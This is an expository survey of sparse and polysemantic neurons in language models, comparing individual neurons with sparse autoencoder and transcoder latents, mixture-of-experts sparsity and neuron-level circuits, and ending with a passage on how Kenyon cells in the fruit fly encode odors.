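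Small groups of neurons can account for individual predictions. The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Setting every neuron to zero except a group of 11 preserves 95 percent of that probability, while setting only those 11 to zero reduces it to about a fifth. The group includes neurons for particular words, for a character's hunger and for the output "eat". In 15 of the 16 prompts tested, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve 95 percent of the probability, and the median was 12. The groups are small partly because the design allows at most 40 neurons across the five layers to be active on any token.

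### The cost in width

The dense network with about the same loss as the main sparse model has only an eighth as many neurons. To measure this cost more generally, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 networks, combining seven widths with four values of K and an unrestricted version. The validation loss approximately follows

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256. The exponents imply that reducing K from 64 to 8 takes a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. This is a modest cost for making each input use an eighth as many neurons.

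This exchange has limits. In the widest networks, with 16,384 neurons per layer, 23 percent of neurons were dead at K = 8 and 16 percent at K = 16, even though the researchers regularly reset neurons that almost never fired. They chose the 8,192-neuron network for most of their experiments partly because only 3.5 percent of its neurons were dead. Wider layers also take more computation, because a top-K layer has to calculate every neuron's activation to find the largest ones.

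TinyStories also makes a high score easier to reach, because children's stories contain far fewer distinct topics and facts than general text. With 8,192 neurons, the model may have enough for most of the important features to each get their own. That would make the high score consistent with the argument of Bricken and colleagues, who predict that features share neurons only when there are more features worth representing than neurons. A model trained on text from the whole internet might need far wider layers to reach the same score.

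### Testing autoencoders on known neurons

The sparse model can also be used to test autoencoders. Each MLP output is a sum of at most eight output vectors from a known set of 8,192, so researchers can check whether an autoencoder finds those vectors.

Korznikov and colleagues compared an SAE with a transcoder on the middle layer of the main model. Both are wide, sparsely active networks, but the SAE receives the MLP layer's output, while the transcoder receives the layer's input and learns to reproduce the output. Both had 8,192 latents and K = 8, matching the layer. The score was the cosine similarity between each neuron's true output vector and the closest learned one, averaged over all neurons.

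The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, while random directions would score about 0.23. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's. The transcoder kept its advantage when K was 4 or 16 and when the researchers used the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. They did three training runs for each setting.

The SAE's poor result is surprising because the data meets its assumptions exactly. The true output vectors would give a perfect reconstruction with eight active latents. The layer's output also seems to have enough dimensions. It has 256, while the compressed-sensing bound for 8 active vectors out of 8,192, with a constant of 1, is 8 × log₂(8,192/8) = 80. The SAE learned other directions that reconstruct the output fairly well, much like the autoencoders that missed most of the features in artificial data.

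Korznikov and colleagues say the transcoder succeeds because it has to imitate the layer's computation, which leaves less room for convenient but wrong directions. Its structure may also help, since it and the layer both compute weighted sums and then select the largest. The additional tests vary the selection rule but keep this form, so they do not show that a transcoder would have the same advantage on a layer that works differently.

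### Compressing sparse neurons into dense ones

The same model allows a direct test of how neurons become polysemantic when a network has fewer of them. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense student layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the sparse teacher layer of 8,192. They trained the student only to minimize squared error and did not limit how many of its neurons could be active. Its error was about 8 percent of the variation in the teacher's output.

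On inputs where a given teacher neuron was active, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80 percent of the average student activity. Each student neuron drew 80 percent of its total from about 150 teacher neurons, close to what r = Fs/N predicts. If the teacher neurons fired independently and any of the 150 could activate the student neuron, the student neuron would fire on about 14 percent of tokens, compared with 0.1 percent for an average teacher neuron.

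One student neuron combines four unrelated teacher neurons. They respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and promote words for body parts, verbs, the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. The student's weights also show that a polysemantic neuron is partly a weighted mixture of the neurons it replaces. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of the teacher neurons associated with each student neuron, giving more weight to those with a stronger association. The average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student neuron's weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the associations.

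Teacher neurons that often fire together also seem to share more student neurons. Their patterns of student activity differed by an average of 0.29, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate), compared with 0.44 for teacher neurons that tend not to fire together. But some of this similarity comes from the method. The researchers average the student's activity over the tokens on which each teacher neuron fires, so two neurons that usually fire on the same tokens will have similar averages even if the student represents them separately. This averaging also inflates the counts of 20 and 150 to some extent, because up to seven other teacher neurons are active at the same time and contribute to the average.

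The experiment isolates the effect of width better than comparing two separately trained language models could, because the student has to perform the same computation as the teacher. But it both reduces width and removes the limit on active neurons, so the two changes together produce the mixing.

### Mixture-of-experts models

According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, mixture-of-experts models should need less superposition, because sharing neurons among features saves little computation when a network computes only its active neurons. The neuron with fifty rare features, for example, fires on 4.9 percent of inputs. Fifty separate neurons would together average 0.05 activations per input, so they would need almost the same computation, and their activations would distinguish the features. But mixture-of-experts models save computation only on whole blocks of neurons, so the argument applies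 fully only if neurons that are useful on the same inputs are in the same expert.

The toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues supported this prediction. Features sent to different experts cannot interfere, which limits the harm from sharing. But the dense network's reconstruction loss was lower by about 0.03 to 0.08, a gap that shrank as the number of experts grew. All the networks had the same total number of dimensions, so those with experts used only a quarter or a fifth as many on each input as the dense network did. The argument applies to networks that do the same amount of computation per input, which would give the experts four or five times as many dimensions in total. When Chaudhari and colleagues matched the number of active dimensions in smaller experiments, they again found less superposition with more experts.

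In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested the idea on 12 trained language models. For 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, they measured how well a simple classifier could detect each concept from one neuron or a few. Single neurons in experts often did nearly as well as larger groups, while single neurons in dense models did worse. The advantage was greater in models that ran a smaller share of their experts. It also appeared when they compared OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, with a dense model of 7 billion.

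These results fit the prediction, but the method favors experts. Herbst and colleagues selected the best expert and layer for each concept and tested an expert only on tokens that the model had sent to it. The router, which chooses experts, had therefore already removed many inputs that might have activated the neuron for other reasons. A neuron can also detect a concept well among the test examples and still respond to unrelated things elsewhere. The experiment shows that experts contain good single-neuron detectors, but not that their neurons are monosemantic.

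Whole experts can still serve unrelated features. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) identified the 20 SAE latents that best predict when a model will choose a given expert and grouped them by meaning. The latents of an expert with a single subject would form one group. On average, they formed 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated features can share an expert because they seldom occur together, the same reason rare features can share a neuron.

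Herbst and colleagues instead describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. The two studies choose their evidence differently. Lasy and colleagues assign each latent to only one expert, which highlights differences between experts and may leave out features they share. Herbst and colleagues look for inputs on which an expert strongly affects the output, which may reveal its main task and miss the others. An expert could have one dominant task and many minor ones, much as a neuron can have one primary feature and several secondary ones.

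### Experts with a single neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, comes closer to a network that spends effort only on active neurons, because each expert is a single neuron. A gating network chooses eight neurons from a large pool, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = Σ gᵢ w_out,i (w_in,i · z)

Here z is the layer's input, gᵢ is the gating network's weight for neuron i, and the two w's are the neuron's input and output vectors. The full layer repeats this computation in several parallel channels, each with its own neurons. The neurons have no activation function, so the gating network determines which are active. In this design, a neuron's firing rate is the share of tokens for which the gating network selects it.

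Unlike a top-K layer, this one does not calculate every neuron's activation. The gating network produces two lists of scores and identifies each neuron by a pair of entries, one from each list. For a million neurons, it needs only two lists of a thousand scores. The largest models use less than 0.1 percent of their MLP parameters on each token. At each of four training compute budgets, they predicted text better than models with ordinary MLP layers trained on the same budget. Adding a ReLU to the neurons made predictions worse, raising perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to 21.1.

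This removes one objection to very sparse layers, that they waste computation on silent neurons. It doesn't settle whether each neuron has a single meaning, and Schug analyzed sets of neurons. In a small model trained on TinyStories, tokens with similar roles activated similar sets. Names formed a group near pronouns, for example, and the sets closest to the one for "dog" included some for other animals. For "wore", even the closest sets were fairly different and belonged to tokens with no clear connection in meaning. As with the ten-feature toy network, a set of neurons can identify a feature even when no single neuron in the set does.

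### Width, the sparsity rule and the loss

In the formula r = Fs/N, a wider layer increases N, the number of neurons. This reduces r, the number of features per neuron, provided the extra neurons do not die or duplicate features that other neurons already represent. A limit on active neurons mainly reduces s, the number of neurons per feature. If an input contains eight features and only eight neurons may be active, the features cannot each activate twenty neurons of their own, as the teacher's neurons do in the dense student. The loss affects F, the number of features worth representing. Cross-entropy rewards a network for representing more features even if it cannot fully tell them apart, so neurons may still represent several features each, even in a wide layer with a strict limit on active neurons.

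The sparsity rule also caps the average firing rate at K/N, so a low rate in such a network is no evidence about its features. Evidence about what the features mean has to come from tests such as those of Korznikov and colleagues. Their scores separate the effect of width from that of the sparsity rule in a wide layer, but they did not score a narrow layer with the same rule. Other researchers could do so, because Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of their networks, including one with 256 neurons per layer and K = 8. If Bricken and colleagues' argument is right, the neurons in that network should be much more polysemantic than those in the 8,192-neuron network, even though both networks use eight at a time.

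## What rarely active neurons in language models respond to

Korznikov and colleagues had to limit their model to eight active neurons per layer, but ordinary transformers with ReLU neurons become sparse without such a limit. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) measured this sparsity in T5, an early Google language model, and ViT, an image classifier built from the same kinds of layers. On average, 3.0 percent of MLP activations were nonzero in T5-Base, or about 92 of the 3,072 neurons in each layer, compared with 6.3 percent in ViT-B16.

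Training produces the sparsity. Before training, about half the activations are nonzero, because random weights make a neuron's input positive and negative equally often. An average over all neurons could hide some that always or never fire, so Li and colleagues also counted how often each neuron in T5's first layer fired over 409,600 tokens. A few fired on about half of the tokens, 93.5 percent fired on fewer than a tenth, and every neuron fired at least once. Wider versions of T5 had a smaller percentage of neurons active on each input, but more active neurons in total.

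### Sparse activity without meaningful features

These low rates may occur because the neurons detect rare features. To test whether sparsity depends on meaningful data, Li and colleagues trained ViT on three kinds of randomized data. The first paired real images with random labels, and the second used images made of random pixels. In both cases, every layer had fewer than 10 percent of its neurons active. A network can still memorize a fixed set of random images, in which case each image is a kind of rare feature. The third experiment therefore used new random pixels and labels at every step, so there was nothing to memorize. About 10 to 20 percent of neurons in the middle layers were active, far fewer than the 50 percent before training.

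In all three experiments, the first four layers were sparser than in a network trained on real images and labels, so a low firing rate in those layers can't measure how many meaningful features the network has learned. The data do affect the rate, since the middle layers were denser in the third experiment, but a network becomes sparse even when it has nothing to learn.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is the way training starts. Suppose a layer's output is the sum of each neuron's activation aⱼ times its output vector vⱼ, and the loss is half the squared distance between this sum and a target y. The effect on the loss of slightly increasing a positive activation aᵢ is

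∂loss/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ (vⱼ · vᵢ) − y · vᵢ

At the start, the output vectors are random, with a mean of zero and no correlation with one another or with the target. Every term then averages to zero except the one where j = i:

average of ∂loss/∂aᵢ = aᵢ × average of ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive

An active neuron initially adds noise to the output, so training reduces its activation regardless of the data. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy loss. The argument covers only the first training steps, because the output vectors soon become correlated with the targets. In T5, however, the share of active neurons fell early in training and then stayed low.

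These experiments show that an activation rate of 3 percent can be explained without rare features. They used an image model, however, and do not show that neurons in a model trained on real text are meaningless.

### Gated layers and the choice of threshold

Most current language models no longer have ReLU neurons. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most widely used design, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. It computes two numbers for each neuron and multiplies them:

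g = W_gate x  
u = W_up x  
a = SiLU(g) × u, separately for each neuron  
output = W_down a

SiLU(g) is g/(1 + e^(−g)), a smooth relative of ReLU. At g = −5 it is about −0.03, and it is zero only when g is zero. *Stochastic activations* (2025) therefore describes SiLU as "not sparse", whereas ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero. If any nonzero activation counts as active, almost every SiLU-gated neuron is active on almost every token.

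Researchers can instead ask how many neurons a model can do without. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep just enough of the largest activations on each token to make up a chosen share of the layer's total absolute activation, and set the rest to zero. They lower that share until the model's accuracy on standard tests falls to 99 percent of its original value. The share of activations set to zero at that point is the "critical sparsity".

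| Model | Share of neurons set to zero, pretrained | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 62% |

These figures and T5's much higher 97 percent measure different things. The T5 figure counts activations that are already zero, while critical sparsity counts activations that can be removed with little loss of performance. Szatkowski and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound, since rules tailored to each layer might remove more. A model's critical sparsity also varied considerably between tasks, so no single number describes how many neurons it needs.

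The result also depends on which signal researchers apply the threshold to. If they rank neurons by SiLU(g) alone, Llama 3.1 8B's critical sparsity falls from 52 to 28 percent. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) explains that this ranking discards neurons with a small gate value but a large u, even though the product of the two may be large. When 85 percent of neurons in Llama 3.2 3B were set to zero, ranking by u gave an average accuracy 9.8 percentage points higher than ranking by the gate.

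Shabalin and Piotrowski use a much stricter rule, keeping only the 32, 64 or 128 largest activations in each layer. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons per layer, the average neuron firing rate is close to 100 percent with a threshold of zero, 41 percent under the critical-sparsity rule and 0.6 percent when only the 64 largest activations are kept.

In mixture-of-experts models, the router adds another source of sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues found that experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts on each token, are about as sparse internally as dense models. If half the neurons in each active expert are dispensable, only about 3 percent of the layer's neurons are needed for a given token. Most of that sparsity comes from the designers' choice of how many experts to run.

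### Positive and negative activations of one neuron

A gated neuron can take large negative values as well as large positive ones, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the two are about equally common. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the neuron's value is approximately g × u. A large u then makes the value strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of u. The neuron therefore responds most to two input directions, W_up + W_gate and W_up − W_gate, where each W is the neuron's own row of weights. These directions are almost orthogonal in the models they examined. The layer adds the neuron's output vector in the first case and subtracts it in the second.

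A single gated neuron can represent two unrelated features, one with positive activations and the other with negative activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units, which gives 20,480 signed neurons in a Gemma 3 4B layer. A firing rate measured from absolute values combines the two.

### Early layers and later layers

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing to search Pythia models for neurons that detect particular features. Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a feature from the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1, it finds the neuron that best detects the feature. The researchers tested more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

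Many neurons in early layers each responded to a large number of unrelated word sequences, including "social security" for some neurons. Based on the weights, features seemed to share neurons much more in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest. Neurons that seemed dedicated to a broad context, such as Python code or French, were mostly in the middle layers. Larger models needed fewer neurons on average to represent a feature, but the effect of size varied. Some features gained a dedicated neuron, some split into finer features and many did not change.

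A classifier can also pick out a neuron that detects a feature well in the test data but doesn't represent it. If researchers test for politicians using only politicians' names and random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will do well, because few random words refer to people. The examples without the feature therefore have to include near misses, such as the names of people who aren't politicians.

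### Neurons compared with learned dictionaries

Researchers usually respond to polysemantic neurons by training an SAE or a transcoder. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether this improves on the neurons themselves. They ran standard autoencoder tests on the neurons of several models, both with all activations and with only the 10 largest. In the description test, a language model summarizes what activates a unit and then predicts its activity on new text. The probing test measures how well a few units detect labeled concepts. The scores below are for middle layers.

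| Units | Description, Gemma 2 2B | Description, Llama 3.1 8B | Probing, Gemma 2 2B | Probing, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.79 | not tested | 0.85 | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Top 10 neurons | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Keeping only the top 10 neurons nearly closes the gap in the description test, but it lowers the probing scores to slightly below those of an untrained model. The rule seems to make neurons easier to describe by removing their weaker activations, some of which carry information. The untrained model has no score with the top-10 rule, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in descriptions would appear without training.

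One author also rated 50 units of each kind from the ten texts that activated them most, without knowing which kind each unit was. The rater found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons, 32 of the top-10 neurons, 35 of the SAE latents and 23 of the transcoder latents. The neurons did about as well as the SAE latents, mainly because most units of both kinds had no clear pattern. The transcoder did better, largely because more of its latents responded to surface patterns such as a particular word.

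### Strong and weak activations

Neurons in Gemma 3 4B are as interpretable as transcoder latents only at their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this by giving a language model ten text excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asking it which unit a new excerpt belonged to. Toy neurons with one primary feature and several secondary ones would show the same pattern.

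One neuron in layer 22 of Gemma fires on "red" and "transparent", and also on words such as "display", "visible" and "redirect". When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", this neuron is active along with one that responds to color words in general and another that responds to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". None of the three represents only the color red, but together they narrow down the possible meanings.

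A transcoder trained on that layer had latents whose strongest activations were all on "red". One latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the first neuron's output vector and 0.78 with the best combination of four neurons. The transcoder had in effect learned a small group of neurons that fire together, like the "social security" group that Gurnee and colleagues found with sparse probing.

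To see how common this is, Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 random neurons from the layer and sorted each one's activations into 16 groups according to which other neurons were active. A language model shown examples from two groups could assign a new example to the right one 93 percent of the time. In a harder version, the model was shown only texts that activated the four other neurons most associated with each group, and it was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The neurons that fire alongside a neuron therefore help indicate which of its meanings applies. The groups are weaker evidence about how many features a neuron represents, because even a neuron for a single broad feature, such as French, could have distinguishable groups for poetry and law.

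### Word pairs

Learned dictionaries have their clearest advantage on rare phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health". For each pair, they searched the first six layers of each model for the single unit that best distinguished text containing the pair from text containing only one of the two words. They then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit.

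| Units | Pairs found in the unit's strongest example |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder latents | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder latents | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

The neurons still did fairly well on the detection test. In a typical early layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron ranked a text with the pair above a near miss about 88 percent of the time, and a classifier using eight neurons did so more than 98 percent of the time. Combinations of neurons carry information about the pair, but no single neuron has the pair as its main meaning. The test for a main meaning is strict, because a neuron that has a word pair as a secondary feature would fail it.

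The transcoder results depend on how the transcoder was trained. The Qwen transcoder in the table used the hierarchical Matryoshka design. A plain top-K transcoder for the same model detected the pairs about as well but matched only 2.6 percent of them, about an eighth as many. A low match rate therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a feature.

Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 routed experts of 704 neurons, or about 90,000 neurons, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. By the formula r = Fs/N, more neurons should mean fewer features per neuron. The 20.1 percent figure is consistent with that, but the two models differ in many other ways. Gemma 4 also has a shared expert that runs on every token. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced 23 prompts, this expert had more influence than all the routed experts together in most layers, so the neurons that match word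 pairs may not be the most influential.

### Transcoder latents that match single neurons

Many transcoder latents turn out to be close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same signed neuron. They examined 13 published transcoders. For the Gemma 3 models, about two-thirds of the way through the layers and with a threshold of 0.6, they found:

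| Model | Share of latents that match a neuron | Share of latent activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The matching latents are a minority of the dictionary but account for most of its activity, because they fire far more often than the others. This may explain why Ye and colleagues, who counted latents without considering how often each fired, found so little overlap between latents and neurons. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, 66 percent of transcoder latents resembled no neuron and only 3 percent closely matched one.

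A matching latent fires less often than its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median ratio of their firing rates was 0.34, counting a neuron as active when it was among the top 32. The latent may respond to only one of the neuron's meanings, with other latents covering the rest, or it may have a higher threshold and miss weak occurrences of the same feature. The ratio is consistent with both explanations, and counting the top 64 neurons as active would change it. The latent's firings also don't always coincide with the neuron's strongest activations. When the matching latent was the most active in the transcoder, its neuron had a median rank of 12 in the layer, but when the latent ranked 32nd, its neuron's median rank was about 250.

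Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the most trustworthy latents in a transcoder are those that match neurons. They trained pairs of top-K transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the latents that appeared in both. With 32,000 latents, 9,800 recurred, of which 7,600 matched neurons. With a million latents, only 22,000 recurred, which is close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. About half of those 22,000 latents matched neurons. Latents that matched no neuron also tended to stay close to their random starting directions.

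This finding does not hold for every kind of transcoder. With the JumpReLU design and 262,000 latents, 67,000 latents recurred but only 13,000 latents matched neurons, so at least 54,000 recurring latents matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. Most active latents in a JumpReLU transcoder also moved well away from their starting directions. Alignment with neurons can depend on initialization. When the researchers initialized a top-K transcoder's encoder with neuron directions, the share of latents whose encoder resembled a neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent.

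A second argument is about faithfulness, or whether the transcoder computes its output in the same way as the layer. The researchers compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer, which list how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The latents that match neurons reached the same similarity on their own, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. In late layers, keeping the layer's most active neurons worked better than using a transcoder. The test covers only small changes to the input, so a latent that scores poorly could still predict the effect of a larger change, such as removing a word.

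The third argument comes from replacing a model's MLP layers. When the researchers kept only the top neurons active in Gemma 3 4B and changed nothing else, the model's predictions were poor. They then trained a linear correction to each layer's output, which brought the predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately. They conclude that transcoders use some of their capacity on details that do not affect predictions. However, the comparison is biased toward neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match the original model's predictions, while the published transcoders had no such additional training.

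### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a particular behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. They set every unit outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

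faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no units) / (preference of the full model − preference with no units)

About 200 neurons gave a faithfulness close to 1, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the preference. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, each counted separately at every token in the sentence. Circuits of SAE latents needed about as many units.

Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which has no privileged basis, instead of neurons in the sense of hidden units. Circuits made from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from those coordinates. A better method of choosing units closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs. It uses a simplified, linear version of the model to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the choice of verb, then multiplies that estimate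 by the change in the neuron's value between the two versions of a sentence.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

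This is strong evidence that individual neurons can have understandable effects, but not that each neuron has only one meaning. A neuron can help represent fifty features and still play a single role in questions about capitals, because the other 49 features are absent from those questions. Some of the descriptions suggest that neurons do have several meanings. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as responding to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues also chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so the other 234 may be harder to understand.

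Arithmetic gives a second example. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy from about 94 to 24 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that wrote to the same part of the layer's output, and removing their contributions reduced accuracy to 31 percent. Removing only the 63 that closely matched the neurons left accuracy at 75 percent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of training. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy from 75 to 31 percent, so they seem to carry information that matters once the closer matches are gone.

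### When neurons are enough

The case against analyzing individual neurons is strongest for early layers, rare phrases and weak activations. No neuron in Gemma 3 4B responded mainly to one of the tested word pairs, but a few neurons together could detect almost any of the pairs. Someone who examined those neurons one at a time would miss the feature. A transcoder can give such a feature its own latent, but in the Qwen results it often failed to.

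For late layers and strong activations, the top neurons do most of what a transcoder does. They are about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features, and they give circuits of similar size to those built from SAE latents. They need no extra training, and because they are part of the model, the model certainly computes them. Ye et al. and Arora et al. both recommend neurons as the baseline that any learned dictionary should beat, which seems right because dictionaries improve on neurons so little in many tests.

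Estimates of feature firing rates depend heavily on the choice of unit. The Gemma 3 4B transcoder in the table above has an average of 47 active latents per token. Roughly 23,000 latents that match neurons account for about 30 of these, so each fires on about 0.13 percent of tokens on average. The other 152,000 latents that fire at all account for the remaining 17, so each fires on about 0.011 percent. The very low average firing rate is therefore mostly due to latents that match no neuron, and the evidence that the model uses those latents is also the weakest.

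## How Kenyon cells encode odors

A Kenyon cell fires for few odors, but this does not show how many different patterns of input can make it fire. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, researchers can study both questions because they can record the cells' responses and trace each cell's inputs back to particular odor receptors.

### From receptors to output neurons

An odor first activates olfactory receptor neurons, most of which have only one type of odor receptor. Neurons with the same type of receptor connect to the same glomerulus, a small cluster of synapses. Parnas, Manoim and Lin (2024), in *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, count 51 glomeruli, though other counts differ slightly. Projection neurons then carry the signals to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses, and the mushroom body, where flies learn about odors. Elkahlah, Rogow and colleagues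 (2020), in *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*, report about 150 projection neurons that each serve a single glomerulus, and about 2,000 Kenyon cells in each hemisphere of the brain.

The 2,000 Kenyon cells then converge on only 34 output neurons, according to *Plasticity-driven individualization of olfactory coding in mushroom body output neurons* (2015). Some of these output neurons promote approaching an odor and others promote avoiding it.

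Learning changes the synapses between Kenyon cells and output neurons. When a fly receives an electric shock while smelling an odor, certain neurons release dopamine onto the Kenyon cells' connections to "approach" neurons. The dopamine reaches both active and inactive Kenyon cells but weakens only the synapses of those active at the time. The odor then excites the "approach" neurons less, so the fly tends to avoid it. Rewards have the opposite effect because they weaken connections to "avoid" neurons.

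If a second odor activates many of the same Kenyon cells, it also acts through the weakened synapses, and the fly will avoid it too. Suppose that two odors each activate 5 percent of the 2,000 cells, independently of each other. Each odor activates 100 cells, and they share about 5. If each odor activates 20 percent, they share about 80 of 400, so learning about the first odor would affect about a fifth of the second odor's cells instead of a twentieth.

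### Inputs to each Kenyon cell

An olfactory Kenyon cell has between 3 and 10 claw-shaped branches, each of which receives input from one projection neuron. Elkahlah and colleagues give an average of five claws, but the number depends on the type of cell. Of the three main types, γ cells have about seven claws, αβ cells about five and α′β′ cells about three.

Kenyon cells determine how many claws they have. When Elkahlah and colleagues killed some of the precursor cells that produce Kenyon cells, the surviving Kenyon cells had the usual number of claws, and the projection neurons made fewer connection sites to match. When the researchers increased the number of Kenyon cells, the projection neurons made more sites. Odor responses remained sparse in mushroom bodies with fewer Kenyon cells.

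Each Kenyon cell seems to receive a largely random set of inputs. Caron, Ruta and colleagues (2013), in *Random Convergence of Olfactory Inputs in the Drosophila Mushroom Body*, traced the connections and concluded that inputs from different glomeruli converge on Kenyon cells at random. The combinations differ even between the two hemispheres of one fly. There are about 2.3 million ways to choose five glomeruli from 51, so 2,000 cells use fewer than one in a thousand of them, and two cells seldom have the same set.

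Later work found some structure in the wiring. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) used electron microscopy to test the random-wiring hypothesis in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*. A review by Parnas and colleagues describes the wiring as random but biased. Some glomeruli connect to more Kenyon cells than chance would predict and others to fewer, and certain glomeruli that respond to food odors share Kenyon cells more often than expected. The uneven number of connections is compatible with random wiring, because each cell could still draw its inputs at random from a pool in which some are more common, but the extra sharing is not, because it concerns which inputs occur together.

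The 8 percent of Kenyon cells that receive mainly visual input show the first kind clearly. Ganguly, Heckman and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body*, mapped the larger of two groups of these cells using a wiring diagram of a whole fly brain. Each cell had one to seven inputs. The combinations were consistent with random sampling, but some inputs were far more common than others in both hemispheres. The question is still open for odors. *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* (2025) describes two contrasting hypotheses about the connections and calls the circuitry that turns glomerular signals into Kenyon cell activity an "enigma".

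### A cell with seven inputs

A Kenyon cell has a high firing threshold, so it fires only when several of its inputs are active at once. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* (Jortner, 2013) gives a simple model in which the inputs are independent, equally strong, and either active or silent. The cell fires if the number of active inputs reaches its threshold.

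Consider an idealized cell with seven inputs, each active for 30 percent of odors, and a threshold of five. The share of odors that make it fire is the sum of three terms:

exactly five inputs active: 21 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7² = 2.50%  
exactly six active: 7 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7 = 0.36%  
all seven active: 0.3⁷ = 0.02%  
total: q ≈ 2.9%

There are 21 ways to choose five of the seven inputs, 7 ways to choose six, and one way to choose all seven, so 29 of the 128 possible input patterns can make the cell fire. The cell is silent for 97 percent of odors, but its firing does not indicate which of the 29 patterns is present. When it fires, any particular input is active 73 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent over all odors.

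Each of the 29 patterns has at least five of the same seven inputs active, so any two patterns share at least three active inputs. One could describe the cell as responding to a single property, "at least five of these seven inputs are active", or to 29 different patterns. Both descriptions are correct, and the cell's firing rate is the same under either.

The firing rate depends heavily on the threshold and on how often the inputs are active.

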